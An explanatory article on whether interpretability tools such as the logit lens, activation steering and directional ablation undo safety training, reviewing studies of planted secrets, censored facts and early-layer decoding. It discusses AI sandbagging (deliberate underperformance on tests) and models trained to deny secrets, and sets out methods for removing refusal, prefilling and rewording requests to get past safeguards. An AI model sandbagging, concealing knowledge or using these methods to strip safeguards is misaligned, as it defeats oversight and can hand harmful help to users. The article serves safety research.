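# Do tools for finding hidden knowledge in AI models also bring back suppressed dangerous abilities?

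## How a model can know something and not say it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. These models are trained on a large share of the public internet, along with books and scientific papers, and some of what they learn could help a person do serious harm. Developers therefore train them further to decline certain requests. Other researchers, often at the same companies, build tools that read or change the numbers inside a running model, in part to find out what it has learned but does not report. Elicitation means getting a model, by any method, to show knowledge or ability that it does not show by default.

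A tool that uncovers a fact missing from a model's answers works the same way whether the fact is missing by accident or because a developer suppressed it, so tools for finding hidden knowledge can undo work to suppress dangerous abilities. How far they do so has to be tested, because it depends on what safety training changes inside a model and on what each tool recovers.

Part of the difficulty is that developers do not write a model's knowledge into it directly. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process, but the model learns its abilities during training, usually through mechanisms the developers do not understand. Knowledge of dangerous chemistry, for example, is not stored in a file that developers could delete. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the learned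 mechanisms are, and Sharkey and colleagues list extracting latent knowledge among the field's goals.

### From text to the next word

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, each vector has 1,600 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, a small network that processes one token at a time and often retrieves facts. Each component computes an adjustment and adds it to the vector it receives instead of replacing it.

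The running total is the residual stream: the vector that a language model carries from layer to layer for each token, which every layer reads and adds to. If h stands for this vector, then

h after layer n = starting vector + everything that layers 1 to n have added.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes the residual stream as the shared channel through which a model's components exchange information. Because the components only add to the stream, researchers can stop at any layer and copy out the vector to study, or alter the vector and let the computation continue. All the tools below depend on being able to read or change the stream in this way.

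After the last layer, the model multiplies h by an output matrix W, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, to get one score per token. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The program then picks a token, often the most probable one, appends it to the text and runs the process again.

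The last step turns thousands of numbers into a single token, so the residual stream can contain a lot of information that doesn't affect which token the model outputs. Barez and colleagues note that a vector may hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later component uses.

### Safety training, refusal and unlearning

After pretraining, its first round of training, a model continues whatever text it receives. Safety training then turns it into an assistant with limits. Developers show the model examples of good answers, then adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine what each layer computes) to make the answers that human or automated judges prefer more likely. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim as a model that helps with innocuous requests and refuses harmful ones. Developers rarely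 rely on safety training alone. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes a strategy of defence in depth, which combines safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that the failure of any one does less damage.

Refusal is the most visible product of safety training, and refusals often open with stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". To refuse selectively, a model has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so it must have some internal representation of the forbidden subject. But a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered, because the model may use exactly the same words to decline a question it could answer perfectly and one it would get wrong.

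Unlearning is a more ambitious kind of training, meant to remove specific knowledge from a finished model rather than make it refuse. Developers commonly train the model to perform badly on text that covers the knowledge to remove, while keeping its performance on text that covers everything else. They then test it on the removed subject. If its score drops to the level of guessing, the knowledge may be gone, or it may still be in the parameters but no longer accessible to the model from the test questions.

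Training can change what a model says without deleting what it learned. Most such training scores the model's outputs and adjusts its parameters until the outputs score well. Many different parameter settings would produce the same polite refusals, including some that remove the dangerous knowledge and others that keep it but divert the answer at a later step. Scoring outputs does not favour removal over diversion, and a small diversion may well be easier to learn. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, describes preference training as a behavioural filter that mostly affects the style of responses and how they begin, and leaves the circuits for core knowledge largely alone. That description is a one-sentence summary in a survey and rests on a single citation, so it is safer to treat it as a plausible hypothesis than as an established result.

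Better evidence comes from tests of harmless knowledge. *Inside-Out* (2025) measured the factual knowledge of three language models by scoring candidate answers both with a function of the model's internal states and with functions that use only what the model expresses outwardly. By its definition, a model has hidden knowledge if some internal function ranks right answers above wrong ones more accurately than any external function can. In all three models the internal scores showed more knowledge, with an average relative gap of 40%. The gap between knowing and saying is therefore a general feature of these systems, and it can arise without deliberate suppression. This definition makes "know" testable, but it covers only ranking, and picking the right answer out of a set is easier than producing it unaided.

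None of this shows that the knowledge is always still there. Knowledge that a model doesn't express may be suppressed, meaning it remains in the model, or absent, meaning the model never learned it or has lost it. The two can look identical in the model's outputs, and telling them apart is much of the reason for examining its internals.

Looking inside a model requires white-box access, which includes its parameters and the vectors it computes on the way to an answer. Most people who use a commercial chatbot have only black-box access, which is limited to the model's inputs and outputs. Developers have white-box access to their own models, and everyone has it to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Defence in depth is also weaker for open-weight models, because a filter on a company's servers offers no protection when a copy of the model runs on someone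 else's machine.

### Reading a vector early: the logit lens

The simplest of the white-box tools is the logit lens. It reads an intermediate layer's vector as word probabilities by applying the model's final output step to it early:

probabilities at layer n = softmax(W h), with h taken from layer n.

A model normally applies W only to the vector from the last layer. In 2020 a pseudonymous blogger, curious about how GPT-2's guess took shape, applied it to the other layers and found that the results often made sense. Very early layers tended to give nonsense or shallow guesses, such as words of the right grammatical type, and later layers gave better ones. Barez and colleagues give the example of a twelve-layer model that reads the sequence A B C A B. The lens may show the correct continuation, C, entering the top twenty candidates at layer 6 and then climbing to first by the last layer.

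The method works because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the vector changes gradually and stays in roughly the format that W can decode. But Barez and colleagues stress that intermediate layers may organise information quite differently from the last one, in which case the lens will garble or miss it. (The Jacobian lens, a 2026 refinement, first multiplies the intermediate vector by a matrix that records how, on average, small changes at that layer affect the final layer's vectors. It thus estimates which words the vector inclines the model to produce, at that point in the text or later.) Barez and colleagues also object that the lens shows what an observer can decode from a vector without testing whether the model uses that information, which bears directly on hidden knowledge.

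### Comparing two layers: layer contrast

Layer contrast turns the logit lens from a way of reading into a way of choosing words. It prefers words whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one. Writing p(w) for a word's probability at the earlier layer and q(w) for its probability at the last,

score(w) = log( q(w) / p(w) ).

Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, devised the method to reduce hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce fluent falsehoods. Their example is the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" sounds natural and has a high probability at every layer. The probability of the correct answer, "Olympia", starts low and rises as the upper layers add factual knowledge. Subtracting the early layers' predictions from the later ones removes much of the advantage "Seattle" gets from sounding natural.

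Suppose, for example, that word A has probability 0.5 at both the earlier layer and the last layer, while word B's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4. Ordinary decoding, which takes the most probable word at the last layer, picks A. Under layer contrast, A scores log(0.5/0.5) = 0 and B scores log(0.4/0.1) = log 4 ≈ 1.39, so the method picks B. If these are the only two candidates, applying softmax to the scores gives B a probability of 0.8 and A a probability of 0.2.

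But the ratio alone can favor a word that is still very unlikely. A word C that rose from 0.00001 to 0.01 would score log 1,000, about 6.9, which is higher than both A and B. Chuang and colleagues therefore consider only words whose final probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely word's, and they used a tenth in their experiments. In the example, that makes the threshold 0.05, which includes B but not C. They also choose the earlier layer separately for each token, picking the candidate layer whose probabilities differ most from the last layer's.

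On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the method raised the scores of the LLaMA family of models by 12 to 17 percentage points. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) kept the formula but chose the earlier layer by where the model's attention falls. With LLaMA-7B, on the TruthfulQA measure that allows several correct answers, ordinary decoding scored 40.4%, the original method 56.5%, and the best of the new variants 62.8%. With Mistral-7B, the new variants made almost no difference. *PruneCD* (2025) reports that on the newer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the original method often chose the earliest layer available, where the comparison was too weak to be useful. Layer contrast is evidently sensitive to the model and the choice of layer, so when it fails to bring out a fact,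 the method itself may be the cause.

### Pushing the vector: activation steering

The logit lens leaves the model's computation alone, and layer contrast changes only the choice of words at the end. Activation steering changes the computation itself, by adding a chosen vector to the residual stream while the model runs, to push its behaviour one way:

new h = h + αv.

Here v is the direction of the push and α its strength. A negative α pushes the opposite way.

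In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) obtained v from a single pair of prompts. They ran a model on the word "Love" and on the word "Hate", recorded the internal vectors at one layer, and subtracted the "Hate" vectors from the "Love" vectors. Adding the difference while the model continued some other text made the continuation warmer. When they added a vector for weddings at the best layer of GPT-2 XL, more than 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without it.

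They wanted to shift sentiment and reduce toxic language, but also to bring out abilities that ordinary prompting leaves unused. They argue that a model that has learned from eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians may contain the machinery for both eloquence and mathematics. But if it predicts its training data accurately, it will give eloquent mathematical prose a low probability, because it has seen none, and there may be no prompt that produces any. Adding vectors might activate both pieces of machinery at once. They call this presumed unused ability an "elicitation overhang". Bringing out suppressed abilities was therefore close to the purpose of steering from the beginning, although the examples were harmless.

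A single pair of prompts differs in accidental ways as well as in the intended one. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) reduced that problem by building its vectors from a whole dataset of contrasting pairs. The general form of this idea is the difference in means, a direction found by subtracting the average internal state on one set of prompts from that on another:

v = average h on set 1 − average h on set 2.

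Averaging tends to cancel out whatever the prompts within a set don't share. When one set consists of harmful requests and the other of harmless ones, the result is called the refusal direction because it strongly affects whether a model refuses.

Barez and colleagues also warn that a steering direction found on one set of prompts, or in one model, may not work on another. They add that steering that changes behaviour as intended may also have other effects, or may work in an unintended way, so its success does not by itself explain how the model produces the behaviour.

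### Taking a direction out: directional ablation

The last tool removes something. Directional ablation deletes the part of the residual stream that lies along one direction. If r is that direction, scaled so that its length is 1, then

new h = h − (r·h)r.

The dot product r·h measures how far h extends along r. Multiplying r by this number gives the part of h that lies along r. Subtracting that part from h leaves only the part at right angles to r, which is unchanged.

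*Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) applied the same geometry to word vectors, the fixed lists of numbers that earlier language software used to represent words. In those vectors, occupations leaned towards "he" or "she" in line with people's stereotypes. The paper's remedy was to find a gender direction from pairs such as she–he and woman–man, subtract the component along it from words that should be neutral, and rescale what remained. Later researchers used the same projection to test whether a model uses a piece of information. In this test, which Barez and colleagues describe under the name amnesic probing, researchers remove the information from the model's internal vectors and see whether its performance suffers. If it does, the model was using the information. Unchanged performance doesn't show that the information was unused, because the model may hold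 it in a second form or reach the same behaviour by another path.

Arditi and colleagues used directional ablation to investigate how a direction affects a model's computation. They apply it at every layer and token position because a later layer could otherwise write the removed component back in. When r is the refusal direction, this procedure can stop a model from refusing, and the result is often called an abliterated model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same formulas for steering and ablation, but treats the outcomes as tests of whether a direction is relevant to refusal, which is a weaker claim than that refusal operates through it.

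### A worked example

Real residual streams have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to see the difference between pushing and removing. Let h = (5, 5) and r = (0.6, 0.8). The length of r is 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The component of h along r is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7.

Ablation subtracts 7r = (4.2, 5.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose component along r is zero. Steering with v = r and α = −2 subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (3.8, 3.4), whose component along r is 5. This steering subtracts the same vector from every input, whereas ablation subtracts each input's full component along r. For the vector (1, 1), whose component along r is 1.4, steering would overshoot and leave −0.6, while ablation would again leave zero.

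We now add an output step with a vocabulary of two words. The row of W for "Sorry" is (0.1, 0.3) and the row for "Sure" is (0.2, 0.1). The original vector gives scores of 2.0 and 1.5, which softmax turns into 62% and 38%. The same calculation for the altered vectors gives the following.

| | Vector | Component along r | "Sorry" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | (5, 5) | 7 | 62% | 38% |
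| Steering, α = −2 | (3.8, 3.4) | 5 | 57% | 43% |
| Ablation | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 45% | 55% |

Steering narrows the gap, and ablation reverses it, so the toy model now starts with "Sure". The table doesn't show whether the rest of its answer would be useful.

### Three levels of recovery

A tool may recover any of three different things from a model: a readable concept, which is a telling word in the model's internal states; compliance, which means the model answers instead of refusing; or a usable ability, which means the model produces correct and useful content. Discussions of safety tend to confuse these, and a headline about a model "revealing" forbidden knowledge could refer to any of them.

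A harmless example helps keep them separate. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse every question about chess. A user asks how to checkmate with a king and a rook, and the model refuses. A researcher applies the logit lens to a middle layer and finds the word "chess" among the top candidates. This is a readable concept, but it is weak evidence that the model knows the answer, because the question was about chess and the model had to register the subject in order to refuse. A word that belongs to the answer and does not occur in the question would be stronger evidence. The criticism by Barez and colleagues would still apply, because information that an observer can decode may play no part in what the model does. The word may also appear because it often occurs in text alongside a word in the question. Even without these problems, a single word would not show that the model knows how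 to force checkmate.

If a researcher ablates a direction and the model starts to answer, this compliance shows only that the obstacle to answering is gone, since a language model can write confidently about things it has wrong. The usual measurements have the same limit. Arditi and colleagues score each response twice. The first score comes from a search for stock refusal phrases, which they acknowledge cannot show whether a response is coherent or harmful. They therefore add a second score, based on another language model's classification of the response as safe or unsafe. Together, the scores can distinguish a refusal from a response with harmful content, but neither measures whether the content is true or would work, so a response classified as unsafe could still be useless to anyone who tried to follow it.

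To show that a model has a usable ability, someone has to check its answers by comparing them with known correct ones, asking an expert, or trying them out. In the chess case, the test would be whether the moves are legal and lead to mate. The results should also be compared with the model's performance before suppression, where available, because a tool cannot restore an ability the model never had, and the intervention may itself do damage.

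A negative result at one level does not rule out a positive result at another. If the logit lens shows nothing, the information may still be present in a format the lens cannot decode. A model that refuses a direct question may still answer an indirect one correctly, so researchers can sometimes find the knowledge without examining the model's internal states. Usable ability also comes in degrees. The chess model might recite every rule correctly and still lose track of the board by the tenth move.

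## Planted secrets and censored facts

To measure how well a tool finds hidden knowledge, researchers need a model whose secret they already know. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained open-weight models to hold a trivial secret, act on it and deny having it. They then counted how often each tool revealed the secret.

### Planting a secret

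The researchers trained their simplest models to play a guessing game. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 9B on 300 conversations in which the assistant gives hints about a word such as "gold" or "moon" without stating it, and on 150 examples in which it declines to reveal the word. The word never occurs in the training data, so the model has to infer it from the hints.

Other copies of Gemma learned the user's gender from 500 personal questions (about recommended iron intake, for example) with answers that suit only a man or only a woman. They also trained on refusals to state the user's gender. Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model from Meta, received its secret in the prompt. The secret was a style instruction placed next to an ordinary question and written in Base64, an encoding that turns text into letters and digits. The model learned to decode and follow the instruction but never reveal it.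 All three kinds of model did about as well on tasks that require the secret as the original models did with the secret written into their prompts.

This kind of test can easily overstate how well a tool works, as an early version of the experiment showed. The researchers first trained the word and gender models without any unrelated conversation, which biased the models' internal vectors towards the secret. White-box tools then did unrealistically well on the word models. For the later results, the researchers mixed ten times as much unrelated conversation into the training data.

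A smaller language model acts as the auditor. It receives one question, the audited model's answer, the output of one tool and a description of the kind of secret to look for. It gets one guess if the secret is a word, chooses between male and female if the secret is a gender, and gets five guesses at the hidden instruction. GPT-4 scores how close the best of the five is to the instruction in meaning.

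The white-box tools included the logit lens and a close relative that compares a vector from the residual stream with the vectors the model assigns to its input tokens. The team also used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-expresses a vector as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each feature corresponds to a recognisable concept. Some features are active on almost any text, so the researchers ranked them by

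score(f) = average activation of f on the prompt × log(1 / share of all text on which f is active).

A feature's activation is multiplied by log 2 (about 0.7) if the feature is active on half of all text, and by log 1,000 (about 6.9) if it is active on a thousandth of it, so the rarer feature scores about ten times higher for the same activation. The auditor received either written descriptions of the top features or the tokens closest to them.

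The important black-box method was prefilling, in which the researcher writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. In a variant, the model completes the user's side of the conversation instead. This might work because training taught the model to keep a secret when writing as the assistant, but may not have taught it to do so when writing as the user.

### What the auditor found

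The table gives the auditor's scores when someone asked the model for its secret directly.

| Information given to the auditor | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 1% | 13% | 50% |
| Logit lens | 4% | 21% | 66% |
| Similarity to input tokens | 3% | 52% | 58% |
| Sparse autoencoder, descriptions | 1% | 26% | 87% |
| Sparse autoencoder, tokens | 3% | 42% | 61% |
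| Answers after adding noise to the vectors | 1% | 17% | 57% |
| Prefilled reply | 4% | 96% | 95% |
| Completed user turn | 7% | 97% | 98% |

Reading the model's internals helped uncover the instruction and the gender, but prefilling helped far more and needs no access to the internals. The best white-box tool also differed from one secret to the next, so an auditor who didn't know what kind of secret to expect would not know which tool's output to trust.

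Almost every method failed to recover the secret word, mainly because a model can refuse a direct request without retrieving the word, so on most runs the residual stream contains nothing for a tool to read. When the models were simply asked for a hint instead, the hints alone led the auditor to the word 42% of the time, and the logit lens raised this to 84%. A logit lens that finds nothing during a refusal is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. Prefilling, by contrast, failed because training had strongly suppressed that particular English token. Results improved notably when the researchers combined prefilling with a request for the word in another language.

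To check whether the auditor's clues came from the secret or from the subject of the conversation, Cywiński and colleagues applied the same tools to the original models, which had no secret. On requests for hints, logit lens readings from these models lowered the auditor's score on the word from 42% to 19% and left its guesses about gender at chance, so the clues did come from the training. But the paper's statement that white-box methods consistently help is a little too strong, because on ordinary questions the logit lens lowered the score for the hidden instruction from 24% to 19%.

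A newer white-box method has narrowed the gap with black-box methods. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to take another model's internal vectors as input and answer questions about them in plain English. Training used about a million examples, none from a secret-keeping model. On the direct questions, their oracle scored 21% on the secret word, against 4% for the best earlier white-box tool, and 59% on the hidden instruction, against 52%. It matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three secrets, but prefilling remains far ahead on the hidden instruction. The oracle's answers are also often wrong and give no indication of uncertainty, which is a serious defect in a tool meant for cases where nobody knows the answer.

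Prefilling succeeded, but it requires writing the assistant's words, which an ordinary chat window does not let a user do. The secrets also came from a single round of fine-tuning. Cywiński and colleagues expect that secrets from longer and more varied training might be spread more widely through the model and be harder to extract. They also concede that a patient questioner might have extracted the planted secrets through conversation alone.

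### Facts that a model was trained to censor

Chinese developers train their models to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs, so researchers can study hidden knowledge in these models without planting it themselves. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested elicitation on these subjects with two open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. The models usually refuse, deflect or state falsehoods, but they occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they contain more knowledge than their usual answers reveal.

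The team generated 960 questions on 12 topics and kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They used 10 to tune the methods and 90 to test them. To establish the right answers, they asked GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model, each question 20 times and extracted individual facts from its responses. They kept the more than 1,500 facts that recurred and passed a check by another model. An automated judge then recorded which facts each answer mentioned and which it contradicted. This measures whether the recovered content is true, which a count of refusals would not.

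Few-shot prompting put 16 unrelated questions with truthful answers in the prompt before the real question. In plain continuation, the model continued a document without any chat format. Honesty fine-tuning trained the model on conversations, none about China, in which an assistant admits to earlier deception. The steering vector was the difference between the model's mean internal states under instructions to be accurate and under instructions to be inaccurate. For directional ablation, the team used existing versions of the two models with the refusal direction removed. Those versions had also been lightly fine-tuned to repair damage.

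The next table pools ten answers to each question. A fact counts as revealed if the answers state it correctly more often than they contradict it, and as contradicted if they contradict it more often.

| Method | Qwen3-32B: revealed | Contradicted | Qwen3-VL-8B: revealed | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 22.2% | 26.5% | 43.8% |
| Instruction to be truthful | 76.1% | 19.6% | 26.9% | 42.0% |
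| Prefilled reply | 77.4% | 14.7% | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Completed user turn | 53.6% | 21.0% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Plain continuation | 85.1% | 7.5% | 60.9% | 22.1% |
| Few-shot prompting | 85.9% | 8.3% | 49.7% | 37.9% |
| Steering | 84.9% | 9.9% | 39.5% | 37.0% |
| Directional ablation | 85.7% | 9.0% | 42.5% | 38.0% |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 77.3% | 16.6% | 73.2% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 97.8% | 0.8% | 97.8% | 0.8% |

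Honesty fine-tuning raised the share of facts the smaller model revealed from 26.5% to 73.2%. None of the training data concerned the censored topics, so the facts must already have been in the model. On the larger model, four different methods reached about 85%, too close together to rank. Completing the user's turn, the best method against planted secrets, made both models reveal less. The larger model usually went on to answer the user turn it had written, and the answer was still censored. Neither experiment is therefore a sound basis for a general ranking of white-box and black-box methods, but in both, someone without access to the model's internals could recover most of the hidden information. The two strongest black-box methods also worked on much larger models. Few-shot prompting raised the share of facts revealed by DeepSeek-R1 from 26% to 92%, and plain continuation raised it from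 40% to 81% for Qwen3.5-397B.

No method removed every falsehood. Even under plain continuation, 17% of the larger model's individual answers contradicted at least one fact, compared with 4% for GPT-4.1 mini.

### Breaking concealment or encouraging honesty

Some of the best methods seem to work by impairing a model's ability to hide information, and the appeal to honesty may be secondary. When Casademunt and colleagues varied the examples in few-shot prompts, they found that filling the prompt with random chat unrelated to truthfulness also produced a notable improvement. This may be because censorship training mostly covered short conversations and its effect weakens in long ones. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a standard collection of instructions and answers, also made the models more truthful, although honesty data worked better.

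When the researchers kept the Alpaca questions but replaced the answers with ones written by DeepSeek, a censored model, the benefit of fine-tuning disappeared. This suggests that whether fine-tuning weakens censorship depends on the answers used. The original answers may have carried some of an uncensored model's habits, so "impairment" explains the few-shot result better than the fine-tuning result.

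Other evidence also suggests that the truth stays available while the model conceals it. The team showed Qwen3-32B its own answers as if another model had written them and asked whether they were accurate. It separated truthful answers from untruthful ones with a balanced accuracy of 86% (the average of its accuracy on each kind), close to the uncensored model's 92%. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on internal vectors, reached 71%. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (Shi, Tifft and Xing, 2026) found that a probe could still distinguish harmful hidden instructions from harmless ones when the prompt included an order not to mention them.

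Probe results need careful controls, however. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) trained probes to separate 24 politically sensitive prompts from 24 matched ones and got 100% accuracy on the training prompts in every model. Probes trained to separate food from technology also got 100%, as did probes trained on randomly shuffled labels, because a classifier can separate any two groups when it has only 48 examples and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A more informative test was to leave one political topic out of training and then classify prompts on that topic. The probes got 94% to 100% at their best layers, compared with about 50% for shuffled labels. The models therefore do represent whether a subject is politically sensitive, but this shows only that probes can read the concept.

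### Does ablation distinguish one kind of suppression from another?

A method that breaks concealment can work regardless of what is concealed or whether the concealment is legitimate. Directional ablation is the clearest example, because the prompts used to define the refusal direction are not political. If removing that direction also lifts political censorship, the same operation may let a model both discuss Tiananmen and answer a request for a weapon.

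In single responses to the censored questions, ablation cut refusals from 6.4% to 0.8% in Qwen3-32B and from 17.6% to 0.6% in the smaller model. The share of the smaller model's responses that contained a falsehood rose from 45.4% to 57.8%, mostly because refusals turned into answers. Excluding refusals, the share was about 55% before ablation and about 58% after. Ablation made the model answer more often and mention more true facts, but its answers were no less likely to contain a falsehood.

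Ablation seems to have done more in the larger model. The average answer mentioned 61.2% of the facts, up from 44.9%, and the share of answers with falsehoods dropped from 36.6% to 23.4%. Fewer refusals alone cannot explain the gain in facts, because replacing refusals with answers of the original quality would have raised the average only to about 48%. Perhaps the refusal direction also contributes to evasive and slanted answers. The repair fine-tuning may also have caused part of the improvement, since ordinary chat data improved honesty elsewhere in the same study. The published figures are not enough to separate these two effects. The choice of questions limited the effect on refusals by favouring questions that drew falsehoods over ones the model always refused. Casademunt and colleagues expect that ablation would easily have ranked first on a test of refused questions.

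*Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026), by a member of Taiwan's parliament, compared original and ablated versions of two models on statements about Taiwan and 1989. Scores ran from −1, consistent agreement with the Chinese government's position, to +1, agreement with Taiwan's. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, ablation removed every refusal about 1989 and raised scores by 0.21 to 0.34, but the model still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. In a model from Nvidia, ablation moved scores by at most 0.06. Adding a four-sentence instruction to the prompt brought the ablated Qwen model's scores to between +0.93 and +0.97. Ablation restored compliance across topics, as the inference predicts, but it mostly left in place the learned slant, which is separate from refusal.

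Frank found evidence against the inference by extracting a political direction and a harmful-request direction from each of five models and measuring the angle between them. In four models the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine close to 0 (identical directions have a cosine of 1). In the fifth, GLM-4-9B, the cosine was 0.93 in early layers with one set of political prompts and 0.16 with another. When Frank removed the harmful-request direction from Qwen3-8B, the model still refused 35% of political questions and evaded 23%. Another 13% of its answers were partly factual, and none was fully accurate.

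Differences between the two experiments could explain why this result seems to contradict the Qwen results above. Frank's angles came from 120 pairs of prompts, but the original harmful-request direction came from only eight, and the paper warns that directions estimated from eight pairs are unreliable. Frank's experiments also altered one layer at a time, so later layers may have restored the direction. Perpendicular directions do not rule out a shared refusal mechanism, because the political direction captures the difference in subject between sensitive and neutral prompts. A model could recognise politics and weapons separately and still use the same mechanism to refuse both.

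Removing the political direction gave mixed results. Qwen3-8B stopped refusing but made up answers, substituting Pearl Harbor for Tiananmen, and 72% of its answers had the wrong event or date by the paper's headline count. The paper reports accurate output from three other models after ablation, but the number of accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 out of 32, because these models seldom refused to begin with. *How Alignment Routes* (2026), a follow-up, counted only 9 refusals to 120 politically sensitive prompts, 8 of them about Tiananmen. Ablation has few refusals to remove when censorship takes the form of slanted answers.

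A better-targeted direction may separate political refusals from refusals of harmful requests. In *Refusal Steering*, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) built a direction from political questions that a model refused and ordinary questions that it answered. They adjusted the difference in means to discount directions along which the ordinary questions vary a lot, and chose the steering strength that removed enough refusals while changing other answers least. They report that political refusals almost disappeared in an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model, while it continued to refuse harmful requests on a standard safety test. So ablation and steering can be selective if the prompts are chosen for that purpose. A direction taken from political refusals need not affect refusals of harmful requests, even though a direction taken from harmful requests also affects political refusals in at least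 some models.

### Locked abilities and deliberate underperformance

Researchers have also tested whether elicitation brings back skills, which are closer than censored facts to what developers fear in a dangerous model. They study sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. They usually test password-locked models, which are trained to answer well only when the prompt contains a password. A model's score with the password shows what it can do, so researchers know what score a tool should reach without it.

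Another approach adds random noise to the residual stream, in the hope of disturbing the lock more than the skill behind it, but it did little for the planted secrets. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared it with other methods on locked versions of two Mistral models and reports an accuracy of about 16% after noise for both. Five worked examples in the prompt gave 58% and 51%, and prefilling gave 57% and 50%. The paper's own intervention, which modifies attention heads, reached about 52% on each. The simplest black-box methods again did about as well as the white-box ones, or better.

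They worked less reliably against circuit breaking, which retrains a model to push its internal representations away from their original values. Prefilling reached 61% on one circuit-broken Mistral model but only 25% on the other, and adding noise recovered almost nothing on either. Suppression that disturbs the representations themselves is evidently harder to undo than suppression that only diverts the output.

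Further training is the other standard approach, and its results vary. Fine-tuning on the same password-locked Mistral models recovered between 18% and 39% on average, with large differences between runs. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) had more success with training-based elicitation, but it warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform without being deliberately trained to. Its evidence comes from ten models and one team of investigators. Several white-box techniques looked promising only after the exercise, when the investigators already knew which models were sandbagging.

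The most successful activation methods rely on a similar advantage. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) installed four kinds of lock in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and recovered the locked ability without changing any weights. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) matched fine-tuning with only about 40 pairs of recordings of a model's internal states, each pair taken from one honest run and one sandbagging run, though the method fell short on circuit-broken models. In both experiments, the researchers could switch the lock off and observe honest performance, but an auditor who suspects a real model of sandbagging has no password and so may have no honest run to record.

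## Decoding refused answers from earlier layers

Censored facts are harmless to recover, but answers to requests for help with fraud or hacking are a harder case. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google, tested whether a model that refuses such requests still contains an answer. They concluded that safety training leaves harmful content in a model's earlier layers and adds safeguards in the later ones. If this is right, anyone who can read an early layer can get past the safeguards. Most of the experiments used Llama 2 13B chat, an open-weight model from 2023 that is far behind current ones. The study is therefore mainly of historical interest, but its conclusion still matters as one of the strongest claims about what reading a model's internals can bring back.

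### How early decoding works

Llama 2 13B chat has 40 layers, and early decoding bypasses the later ones for a single token. The researchers run the model on a request and copy the vector at the request's last token from an earlier layer, n. They put that vector in place of the final layer's vector, and the output step turns it into the first token of the answer. The model then writes the rest in the usual way:

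first token: softmax(W h), with h taken from layer n

every later token: softmax(W h), with h taken from layer 40.

This method is the logit lens, except that the decoded token is added to the answer and the model has to continue from it. The team tried every odd-numbered layer from 5 to 39, one at a time.

The prompts came from AdvBench, a set of about 500 direct requests for harmful help. The model refused all of them as written, so the team had another language model reword them to sound less suspicious and kept 100 for testing. About a tenth became harmless when reworded. The rewording alone also got past many of the refusals, since the model answered 39% of the new requests without any intervention.

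### What the response rates measure

Decoding from layer 25, the best single layer, raised the response rate from 39% to 40%, a difference of one request in 100 that could easily be chance. The rate reaches 55% only if a request counts as answered whenever decoding from any of the 13 tested layers after layer 13 produces an answer. Thirteen attempts will usually succeed more often than one, whatever the layers contain, so the higher rate is not enough to support the team's inference that safeguards against different requests sit in different layers.

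The baseline had only one attempt per request, so a fairer comparison would give ordinary decoding several attempts too. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) report such a test on the smaller Llama 2 7B chat in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They used a different set of requests, nearly all of which that model normally refuses. Repeated sampling with varied settings drew harmful answers to about 55% of the set without reading an early layer.

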